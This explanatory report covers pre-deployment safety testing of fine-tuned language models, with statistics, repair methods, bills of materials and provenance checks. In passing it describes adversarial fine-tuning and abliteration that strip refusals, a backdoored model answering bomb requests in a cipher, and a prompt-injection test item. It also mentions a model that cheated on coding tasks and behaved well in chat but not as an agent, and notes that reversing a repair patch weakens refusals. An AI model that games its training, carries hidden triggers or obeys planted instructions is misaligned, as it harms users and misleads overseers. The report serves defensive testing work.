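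The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. For the loan assistant, sensible tests would measure how often it cites sex or religion. The provider chooses the thresholds and doesn't have to compare the system with its parent model, but it must test the system it will release. This requirement is closer to the missing check than anything in the certificates or questionnaires.

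A company that only uses a high-risk system is a deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Many office uses, such as summarising contracts, fall outside both groups. For those uses, the Act does not require anyone to test whether a fine-tuned model still refuses the requests its parent model refused.

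### Should fine-tuners have duties of their own?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that fine-tuners can make rules on the original developers ineffective by adding capabilities or compromising safety features. That is one argument for regulating fine-tuners directly. Another is that the fine-tuner is the party that knows what the training data was and when the model changed, and can test the result before anyone else has a copy.

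The objection is that fine-tuners are too numerous and varied, and their number is growing quickly. Qwen alone has more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. A regulator couldn't examine them all, and students might give up on publishing experiments if they had to fill in the same forms as software companies. Long supply chains also make enforcement harder. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified in many stages across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm.

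*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* considers two alternatives to regulating fine-tuners directly. Lawmakers could require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes people can make. Lawmakers could also clarify how existing liability law applies to fine-tuners, or issue voluntary guidance. The paper concludes that rules for the original developers will probably be necessary, and that direct duties on fine-tuners may also be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

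Rules for original developers suit services like Azure's, where Microsoft controls the training and can block the result. They are much less effective once anyone can download the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make harmful changes more laborious. Tamper resistance also doesn't address problems with an honest supplier's claims-letter adapter, because a developer would presumably want to permit that kind of fine-tuning.

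The objection about numbers is strongest against a duty on everyone who publishes a model. A duty only on those who sell fine-tuned models to businesses would affect far fewer people, and they already have customers, contracts and some money to pay for a test. The duty could simply be to run the same safety test on the parent model and the delivered model and give the buyer both results. This rule would not cover anonymous accounts on model hubs. If a company deploys a model from one of those accounts, it is the only party that a regulator or claimant could realistically hold to account.

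## Testing a fine-tuned model before deployment

A company deploying a fine-tuned model can compare it with its parent model if nobody else has. The company needs both models, a set of prompts and someone to read some of the answers. Anyone who can run the weights can make this comparison, whether the weights came as a full download, an adapter or an import into a cloud service. A company that buys a finished product may not have access to the parent model, and would then have to ask the supplier to run the test.

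### What to run

The company gives both models the same prompts and counts each model's failures. The table shows one way to divide the prompts, with the hospital group's tool for drafting replies to patients as the example.

| Group of prompts | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | How to make an illegal drug at home | The model helps |
| Harmless requests that look suspicious | Which cleaning products are poisonous to a toddler | The model refuses |
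| The company's own domain | A repeat prescription in someone else's name | The draft agrees to it |
| The company's languages | The same requests in Polish or Portuguese | Either kind of failure |
| Tool use | An attached letter with a hidden instruction to forward the patient's record | The model tries to send it |

The test should use the company's production settings, including the chat template, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and how much the weights are rounded. The system prompt can greatly affect the results. For *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples from Qi and colleagues' experiments. In one audit, the model gave harmful answers to 84% of test requests with the system prompt from its training data and to 10% with an ordinary one.

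Content filters should be on for the main test run, because users will have them on too. A shorter run without filters is also worthwhile, because a good filter can hide that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The company would then find out only when someone changed the filter.

The parent model used for comparison should be the official instruct model, even if the fine-tuner started from something else, because the company could have used the instruct model instead. It also helps to run both models on the same server. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to about three percentage points between server instances.

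Public benchmarks cover the first two groups in the table, at least in English. For the others, a company usually has to write its own prompts, with no proof that they measure anything. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for Norwegian public agencies, which had no suitable safety benchmark in their language. In its tool, SimpleAudit, one model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model grades the conversation for severity.

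Before relying on the grades, the researchers checked that the tool could tell ordinary models from abliterated copies of them. With the stronger grading models, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a run of the abliterated one at least 89% of the time. Any company can run the same check by adding an abliterated copy of the parent as a third model in its test. If the copy scores about as well as the parent, something is wrong with the prompts or the grading.

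Gautam and colleagues then compared two candidate models, Borealis and Gemma 3. Which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk, so a single overall score would have hidden the choice the agency had to make.

Tool use has the least evidence. Some of Han and Takahashi's benchmarks have a model write or run code, but none of the studies in this section compares a fine-tuned model with its parent on a company's own tools. Chat tests are a poor substitute for tests with tools. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. After more safety training on chat prompts, it appeared well behaved in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. A company can give the model dummy versions of its tools on an isolated machine and count the actions the model attempts, regardless of what it writes alongside them.

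### How many prompts

Suppose the parent complies with a share p₁ of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model with a share p₂. The number of prompts that each model needs is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is based on the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally safe (the significance level) and 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The formula assumes that the prompts are independent of each other.

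| Parent's harmful-compliance rate | Fine-tuned model's rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 42.5% (the hospital's model) | 33 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,050 |

A collapse in refusals takes little testing to detect. SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts are just enough to detect a doubling from 5% to 10% in the share of unsafe requests a model fulfills, but too few to detect most smaller changes.

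A model that passes a test of 300 harmful prompts without a failure could still comply with nearly 1% of harmful requests. If its true rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of passing. At 1,000 harmful requests a month, a rate of nearly 1% would mean almost ten harmful answers.

Because both models answer the same prompts, the company can do better than the formula. It can ignore the prompts on which the models behaved alike and look only at those where one complied and the other refused. If b is the number that only the fine-tuned model answered and c the number that only the parent answered, the test statistic is

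z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Say that out of 430 harmful prompts the parent answers 22 and the fine-tuned model 43, with 15 in common. Then b is 28, c is 7 and z is about 3.5. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give about 2.7. The advantage depends on the overlap, so 430 is a sensible number to plan for.

Reworded versions of a prompt add less information than the same number of independent prompts. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and found that the similarity between versions multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At worst, a company would need about 1,300 reworded prompts to match 430 independent ones. Asking the same question several times has the same drawback.

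Splitting the results into many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the two models are equally safe and the groups are independent, 20 comparisons at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An unexpected difference in one group, such as fraud requests in Portuguese, is a reason to write more prompts of that kind and test again before blaming the supplier.

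### From results to a decision

The company should set its limits before testing, because a team that has spent two months choosing a model will tend to excuse poor results. It should limit both how much worse the model may perform than the one it was fine-tuned from and how often it may fail, regardless of how the original model performs.

The second limit matters when the parent model is also bad. The credit-risk assistant's parent cited protected attributes to justify two-thirds of its decisions. A fine-tuned version that did so at the same rate would pass any comparison with the parent and still be unfit to assess loans.

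For the first limit, the company calculates the difference between the two rates and a 95% interval around it. For the hospital's model, tested with 200 harmful requests, the difference is 29.5 points, with an interval from about 21 to 38, far beyond any limit a hospital would set. In a closer case, such as 28 failures against 22 in 430 prompts, the difference is 1.4 points and the interval runs from about −1.7 to 4.5. That result is acceptable if the limit is five points, but if the limit is three, it is inconclusive and the company needs more prompts. A finding of "no significant difference" is never enough for approval by itself, because a small enough test will nearly always produce it.

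Han and Takahashi describe the deployer's choice as shipping the model, withholding it or patching it. In practice, the deployer can also restrict its use.

- Deploy the model if it is within both limits in every group that matters for its job.
- Restrict it if the failures are confined to something the company can keep away from it. A model that fails only in Portuguese can serve English-speaking customers, and one that obeys hidden instructions can still summarise documents if it has no tools.
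- Repair it, or return it to the supplier for repair, if it is much better at the job than the alternatives and someone has the access that a repair needs. The repaired model then takes the whole test again, with some new prompts.
- Reject it if it fails at its central task, or if the parent with good instructions would do nearly as well.

The last comparison is easy to forget. The hospital's fine-tuned model scored slightly lower than its parent model on the medical examination, so the hospital had little reason to accept any extra risk unless the new model's drafts were clearly better written.

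### Scores that move when the model has not

A difference between two scores may come from the test itself. Fraser and colleagues examined this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 saved versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the models on Dolly and Alpaca, repeated each run with five random seeds (which fix the random choices made in training) and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Each copy answered the SORRY-Bench prompts.

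Fine-tuning increased compliance in every case despite the noise, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, two Llama models that differed only in their random seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Part of that gap arose because a model at the usual settings picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request in one test and answer it in the next. Repeated tests of the same model varied more after fine-tuning. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, increased compliance in the Llama models but made no clear difference in the Mistral models.

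The seed result means that a supplier can retrain a model on the same data with the same settings and deliver a version that is several points safer or less safe, so each retrained version needs its own test.

Fine-tuning did far less harm when Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. A supplier whose parent model already writes acceptable answers might be able to limit the damage by training on those answers, though the researchers did not test this as a remedy.

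Kaplan's October 2026 study offers a way to separate real drift from noise. Its central step is a null test. Each model answers every question twice, and the test compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Since the model hasn't changed, any difference is noise. Kaplan ran the test on 40 configurations, with questions about whether a model would take more resources or power than its task needed. The two sets typically differed by about three points, and the difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance at the 5% level.

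A company can repeat the null test with one more run of the parent model. If the parent's two runs differ by three points, a three-point gap between the parent and the fine-tuned model means little. Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that each part of the test could reliably detect. This was between about 3 and 11 points for the questions about resources and power. It was higher for harmful requests, between 11 and 23 points, because there were only 35 of them. Halving either figure would take four times as many questions.

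### Answers that the judge misreads

Few companies will have people read thousands of answers, so a language model usually judges whether each one is a refusal. Kaplan found that this automated judge caused only 2% to 16% of the noise and gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored an answer twice. This is a good reason to spend money on more questions before a better judge. The judge's labels could still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time.

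Kaplan replies that a judge's consistent mistakes cancel out when it scores both models. That works if the two models write similar answers, but fine-tuning can change how a model writes. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks including ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions where the correct output is one letter. Some of the models then answered everything with a letter or a word, so they might reply "C" to a request for help with a crime.

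Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many replies that were just a stray letter as unsafe. It rated a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as harmful on 27.0% of the test prompts before the ARC training and 48.7% afterwards. The model had become useless for conversation, but the stray letters could not help anyone commit a crime. The parent model gave no such replies, so comparing the two models did not cancel out the classifier's error.

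Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest two ways to catch this. One is to measure how garbled the answers are as well as how safe they are. The other is to rewrite the harmful prompts in the format of the model's task, so that a model trained to choose between options has to choose between a harmful and a harmless one. The rewritten prompts are also closer to how a company would use such a model.

Even when a fine-tuned model gives coherent answers, whether it appears safer than the original can depend on the benchmark. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful prompts. A buyer who ran only one of these tests would have been confident in a conclusion that the other contradicted.

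Judge models also differ in how they grade serious failures. Gautam and colleagues compared local judges of several sizes with GPT-5. The smallest, with four billion parameters, passed or graded as minor 44% of the failures that GPT-5 graded as severe. The figure was about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, while GPT-5 was inconsistent with its own grades 4% of the time. Companies that cannot send their data to an outside service can therefore use the larger local judges, but not the smallest.

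A count of failures also doesn't measure how severe each one was. Fraser and colleagues used a separate tool to score the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests. Training on Dolly made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average. The Llama model complied more often, but its answers were hardly more toxic than before. One of its answers technically fulfilled the request with essentially harmless text.

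People should therefore read a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The most useful answers to read are those where the two models got different labels, because the result depends entirely on them. In the example of 430 prompts, the labels differed on only 35.

### Reasoning can hide the drift

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators often shorten this reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. Kaplan found that this setting can affect whether a model passes a test.

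The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B and 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of correct and harmful answers, then compared them with a copy trained only on correct answers. The table shows results for the copy trained on 75% harmful and 25% correct answers.

| Measure | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
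| Change in well-behaved answers on resources and power | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions | 2% | 42% |

With reasoning on, Kaplan found that the change was within three points of zero, so a company could test the model carefully, approve it and then cause the problem by turning reasoning off. The model's written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers, so it wasn't planning to misbehave and hiding it. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning first allows the original safety training to take effect again. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift.

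The results for the copy trained only on correct medical advice are more relevant to most buyers, because few suppliers train on harmful advice. Its refusal rate for harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's with reasoning off, and nine points lower with reasoning on, though the smaller drop could have been due to chance. The test had only 35 harmful requests, so these figures are rough, but the direction agrees with the earlier experiments on harmless data.

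A company should test a model at the reasoning setting it plans to use, and also with reasoning off if anyone might later change the setting to save money. It should also count unanswered prompts. On 30% of the questions, the copy trained on correct advice ran out of tokens before answering in at least one attempt, which the original model almost never did. Kaplan's main experiments replaced those attempts with new ones, which may have hidden some of the drift.

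### An agent that looks for sabotage

A fixed list of prompts is suited to detecting accidental drift, but it usually misses hidden behaviour such as a backdoor. Egler, Schulman and Carlini used an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to search for deliberate sabotage. The agent could plan its own tests.

The agent could read the complete training data, question both the fine-tuned model and its parent, run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, adapt those prompts to a suspected attack and write code. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. In one case, the training data taught a model to converse in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The parent gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model gave instructions in cipher.

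Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight sabotaged models and five benign ones, with 20 audits of each. With every tool available, it caught 56.2% of the sabotage at a 1% false-positive rate. The access to training data mattered a great deal:

| What the agent could use | Sabotage caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% |
| The standard benchmark only | 19.4% |
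| The training data only | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

A company that downloads a model from a hub rarely gets the training data, so its chances are closer to those in the first two rows. The full result is more relevant to a cloud provider that runs the fine-tuning, or to a buyer whose contract gives it the data.

The 1% false-positive rate is also unreliable, because it rests on 100 audits of only five benign models, so a single audit can change it. When Egler and colleagues removed only the agent's ability to run code, the detection rate at 1% false positives dropped from 56.2% to 4.2%, while the rate at 5% hardly changed. Losing code execution cannot explain such a large drop at 1%. More likely, one or two benign audits scored very high and raised the threshold.

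Even if the figures are right, most alarms would be false when sabotage is rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 is sabotaged and the agent audits 100,000 models. It would flag 56 of the 100 sabotaged models and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only 56 of its 1,055 alarms, or about 5%, would be correct.

False alarms would be a serious problem for a provider that wanted to ban customers automatically, but they are less serious for a buyer, who only has to examine one model more closely. Some of them also reveal real faults. One benign model, trained on Alpaca, listed ways to destroy property when the agent put the request in a simple letter code, while its parent model decoded the request and refused. A company would want to know about that fault even though nobody had sabotaged the model.

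An audit that used only the training data and questions to the models cost about $1 and took several minutes. A current model would probably find more than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, but it would still need the training data when an attack depends on a trigger it could not otherwise guess. Such triggers are also the main obstacle to finding backdoors in adapters.

### Repairing a model after the fact

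A company that likes a model apart from its lost refusals can try to restore them. Han and Takahashi's patch does this without any training. They find the refusal direction, v, in the official instruct model and then change selected weight matrices in the fine-tuned model:

W' = W + λv(vᵀW)

The term vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output that lies along v, which the patch increases by a fraction λ (20% for the smaller models and 40% for the larger ones). This is abliteration with the sign reversed, so anyone could weaken refusals by reversing the sign in the published patch. One patch fits every fine-tuned model from the same parent, and finding the direction takes a minute or two on one graphics card for models with one or two billion weights.

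Han and Takahashi compared their patch with two earlier methods on the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives. RESTA adds the difference between a safe model and a deliberately corrupted copy of it, and SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activations while it runs. The table gives the average change in points. A negative value in the middle column means the model refused more harmless requests.

| Repair | Safety | Over-refusal | General ability |
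|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi's patch | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

The patch raised average safety above the official instruct model's, with little apparent downside. It did less well on the derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, where it gained 1.3 points on safety but lost 4.4 on over-refusal, and on those of Qwen3.5-27B, where it gained 5.6 and lost 7.6. The patch made three of the eight small Llama models worse overall, including Vikhr-Instruct, which had been safer than its parent before the patch.

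These gains also depend on the three automated judges, whose labels rarely matched. When Han and Takahashi used one judge at a time, the average safety change on the small models could switch from a gain to a loss. Some labels changed from unsafe to safe even though the two answers began almost identically. The patch is worth trying on a model that has failed, but its average results don't justify skipping the second test.

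Seth and colleagues used SafeTune to compare three kinds of repair. A patch edits the finished weights in seconds. Constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning with a safeguard to keep the model from losing its refusals, and takes hours. Unlearning trains the finished model not to give harmful answers. The table shows refusal rates on harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Parent | Before repair | Patch | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
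|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

All three methods recovered a lot, and the slower ones did best where the damage was worst. But a model that refuses 99.1% of harmful requests when its parent refused 78.1% may be refusing almost everything, and the table doesn't show whether it is. Another method, SCRUB, cut a model's score on school mathematics to zero. Several forms of constrained retraining were barely better than ordinary fine-tuning.

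Constrained retraining needs the original training data, so normally only the supplier can do it. The buyer of a downloaded model is left with patching, unlearning or adjusting the model as it runs. If the buyer has the adapter as a separate file, it could also use SafeLoRA, which pulls the adapter's changes back towards those that safety training made in the parent model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA generally made Llama models safer but less accurate, and the smallest lost at least eight points on science questions. SafeLoRA raised the rate of harmful responses in a Qwen model with eight billion weights trained on the same questions.

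The hospital could apply a patch. Seth and colleagues tried several on the model behind that example, and the best of them, SafeMerge, raised its refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0% in 4.3 seconds without lowering its medical examination score. The parent model refused 87.0%, so the repaired model would still answer more than twice as many harmful requests as its parent. A careless repair can also be much worse than none. Another patch, applied at full strength, cut refusals to 13.5% and the examination score to 20.7%.

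The repair to the loan assistant mostly fixed the wrong fault. After a patch and further adjustment, the assistant refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, compared with 91.5% for its parent model, but it still justified 83.3% of its decisions by protected attributes, compared with 66.7% for the parent. A company that checked the repair only with a general safety test would have concluded that it had worked.

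Seth and colleagues caused all the drift they repaired, so they knew what had happened to each model. They leave open whether their advice on choosing a method holds for a third-party model with an unknown history.

### Is the test worth the cost?

Writing the prompts takes the most work. A company might use 430 harmful requests, 250 harmless ones that look suspicious, 300 from its own domain and 200 involving tools. Running these three times on each of two models produces about 7,000 answers. One rented graphics card could generate them in a day if the models have eight billion weights. Reading 300 of the answers at two minutes each takes ten hours. An expert might need several days to write good prompts for the company's own domain, but the company can reuse most of them for the next model.

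A security team could reasonably argue that the week spent on this testing would be better spent on filters and permissions. A model that cannot send email, move money or open customer records can do only limited damage, even if it has a backdoor, which the test would probably miss. The same is true after the next update. For an agent that can take actions, this argument is right, and limiting its permissions should come first.

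Permissions give much weaker protection when the harm is in the text the tool writes. They can't stop a tool that drafts letters from giving a patient dangerous advice or a loan applicant an unlawful reason, because writing the letter is its job. Filters may catch the dangerous advice, but there is little evidence of how well they compensate for unsafe behavior in fine-tuned models. Seth and colleagues added a filter to the loan assistant but did not measure its effect separately. A company that wants to rely on a filter has to test it together with the particular model it will use, with the same test prompts, to find out what gets through.

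A company can match the amount of testing to the model's exposure. An internal tool that summarises contracts for 20 employees and has no access to other systems could be tested in an afternoon with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. That is enough to detect a rise in harmful compliance from 5% to about 25%, which would have caught the worst cases in the laboratory. A public chatbot, or a model that helps decide who gets a loan, justifies the full week of testing.

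## Inventories and proof of origin

A test result applies only to the files and settings that the company tested. If the company later runs something else, the result may no longer hold, and nobody can tell without a record of what it tested and what it is running. Even a few components can be combined in many ways. For example, an insurer with two revisions of a parent model, five adapters, two levels of rounding and two chat templates has 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible setups.

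Adapters make it especially easy to lose track of which model a company is running, because the answers depend on the parent model's weights as well as on the adapter. If the parent's developer publishes a new revision and the company's software downloads it, the adapter file still matches the approved one exactly, but the combined model is new and untested.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, adapters, datasets and software in a system, with their versions and origins. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX treats a model as a component, attaches model-card information to it and lets users list the models it descends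 from. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and for datasets since version 3, and it records relationships, such as one model descending from another. Either format can record what a company needs to know about a fine-tuned model's origin, but someone has to enter the information.

The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies outlined a software bill of materials for AI in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and agreed on its minimum contents in May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) asks for each model's name, identifier, version, producer, file hash, licence and training methods. It also asks for a description that covers the model's known limitations and lineage, including any model it was fine-tuned from. These contents are not mandatory, and the group accepts that a bill of materials cannot secure a supply chain by itself.

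CISA's guidance, published in July 2026, covers all software. It adds hashes and licences to the expected fields and calls for a new bill of materials with every version or update. It also says that authors should state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. This helps a buyer distinguish a supplier who doesn't know a model's parent from one who won't reveal it, since the two have different problems.

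Neither list includes a field for how often a model complies with harmful requests. The G7 group's security metrics cover matters such as resistance to manipulation. CISA also lets authors leave out files that are not code, so a supplier might omit the chat template. A company therefore has to add its own test results and other details to what the supplier provides.

### An example record

The record below is for a fictional insurer that uses a supplier's adapter to draft claims letters. The hashes are also fictional and are shortened for readability. The last column shows whether the insurer has checked each detail or has only been told it.

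| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter and publisher | "claims-letters-lora", Example Claims Software | Contract |
| Adapter revision | Commit 7c1e94d… | Supplier's repository |
| Adapter file hashes | Weights 3fa8…c210; configuration b77e…09d4 | Calculated by the insurer |
| Parent and revision | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, commit 52d0b8a… | Supplier's statement; lineage test agrees on the family |
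| Parent file hashes | Four weight files, listed separately | Calculated by the insurer |
| Declared training data | 20,000 claims letters with personal details removed | Supplier's statement; the insurer has not seen the data |
| Licence | Supplier's commercial licence; Meta's Llama 3.1 licence for the parent | Both documents, read by the legal team |
| Chat template hash | e05d…7b13, same as Meta's | Calculated by the insurer |
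| Settings | 16-bit weights, separate adapter, system prompt version 4, filters on | Deployment configuration |
| Test results | Of 430 harmful requests, the model answered 28 and its parent 22; difference 1.4 points, interval −1.7 to 4.5, limit 5 | Insurer's test, 22 October 2026 |
| Owner | Head of claims operations | Approval form |
| Systems using it | Letter-drafting tool; complaints tool (pilot) | Server records |
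| Retest date | 22 April 2027, or earlier after a change | Insurer's policy |
| Fallback | Previous approved revision, stored internally | Copy checked by the insurer |

A fuller record would also include the results for the other groups of test prompts. The University of Oxford's staff checklist, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, lists much of the same information to record, including an owner, an approved use, the exact version, a review date and a plan for returning to an earlier version.

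### Hashes, pinned revisions and signatures

A hash is a kind of checksum. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same one. If the hash of the file on the server matches the one in the record, the company is running the file it tested. A match doesn't show that the model is safe, because an abliterated model also has a valid hash.

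Pinning a revision means telling the software to fetch one fixed version instead of the latest. This would have kept out the poisoned templates that Mir2k added later. The company has to pin the parent model as well as the adapter. Pinning also blocks fixes, so someone has to watch for security notices and decide when to update.

A digital signature links files to whoever holds a particular signing key. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, under which a publisher signs a list of hashes covering a model's whole folder. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue this way, but companies that download a model still have to set up the signature check themselves.

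Signatures are less useful for quantized copies, in which the weights have been rounded. If a volunteer publishes a quantized copy of a model, the developer's signature on the full-size weights does not cover the new file, and the volunteer's signature would prove only who published it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest volunteer could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. To prove that the copy is faithful, someone would have to repeat the rounding and get an identical file.

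Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to reproduce its quantized (rounded) files exactly. The format has no field for details of the software build that did the quantizing, and those details can change the result. The missing information is not a sign of tampering. In a trial on four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly after working out two settings that the model cards had left out. A company that has the full-size weights can avoid the problem by making its own quantized copy and recording how it did so.

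### Checking a declared parent

Hugging Face's record of which models derive from which depends on what publishers enter. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that the field for the parent model is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Hashes cannot identify a missing parent, because fine-tuning changes the file and gives it a completely different hash. Statistical tests instead check for similarities that survive fine-tuning.

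One method needs only the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models T short random prompts and record the share on which they choose the same next token:

μ = (number of matching tokens) ÷ T

The test then measures how often the supplier's model agrees with unrelated "control" models. If the supposed parent matches significantly more often than every control, the test reports a family link. For example, the supplier's model might agree with its declared parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410. The gap of 11 points is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

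Using 3,000 prompts on more than 600 models with up to four billion weights each, the test found 80% to 90% of the real links. Of the links it reported, 90% to 95% were correct. More prompts found more real links but also more false ones, because the test began to pick up unrelated models that resembled each other. When the tester named a suspected parent in advance, as a company checking a model card would, nearly all reported links were correct. The test would still fail to confirm roughly 10 to 20 of every 100 honestly declared parents, so a failure is a reason to question the supplier but doesn't prove the claim false.

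Methods that read the weights have made fewer errors in small trials. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model and compares the sample with a library of known parent models. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares patterns in matching layers after removing a pattern that all trained models of this kind share. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how likely the observed similarity would be if two models had been trained separately from different random starting weights.

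| Test | What the tester needs | Main trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers only | More than 600 models | 90–95% of reported links correct; 80–90% of real links found |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs | All 13 parents identified; no false links |
| Thakur and Khoury | Full weights | 45 pairs of very small language models | All related and unrelated pairs separated |
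| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Full weights | 210 pairs from 21 models | All related pairs identified |

Even if the 107 pairs were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a false-link rate of nearly 3%. More importantly, Bin Adil and Aamir left out wrong parents from the same family, since those models really are related. But the difference between parents in the same family is often the one that matters most for safety. A buyer of the Aegis model in Han and Takahashi's audit could confirm that it belongs to the Llama-3.2-1B family without learning whether it came from the instruct version or the one with no safety training. To find out, the buyer would have to compare its weights with those of both versions. Thakur and Khoury's test also shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which one came first.

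Merged models are harder to trace, but a company can sometimes work out which models were combined and in what proportions. Most merging methods roughly take a weighted average of the parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir look for the proportions that best reproduce the merged weights. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. This method could expose an uncensored ancestor that the model card leaves out, but only if the tester includes it among the candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model, the calculation assigned a grandparent a share of 0.44.

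Someone who wants to hide a model's origin may be able to defeat these tests. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the publisher is not trying to evade them, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that beat methods once thought robust. The weight-based tests also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers without copying its weights. Even a correctly identified origin is not evidence that a model behaves safely, since most of the models that stopped refusing harmful requests in laboratory studies were built from known, reputable models.

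### How complete the public records are

Many models on Hugging Face lack documentation, but studies differ on how many. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% have none. The studies may have used different snapshots of the site or counted nearly empty cards differently.

Estimates of the share of models with licence details vary even more. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found these details for 8% of models, and a study of 159,000 models cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found them for 32%. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found them for 73%, but it included only models with more than 100 downloads, which are probably better documented.

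Erfan and colleagues used a free tool from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, to generate 97,940 bills of materials in the CycloneDX format. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Training datasets appeared in 39% of the bills, technical limitations in 17% and a safety-risk assessment in 10%. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. The field for intended use was empty in every bill, although Hugging Face asks publishers to describe intended uses and it's unlikely that none did.

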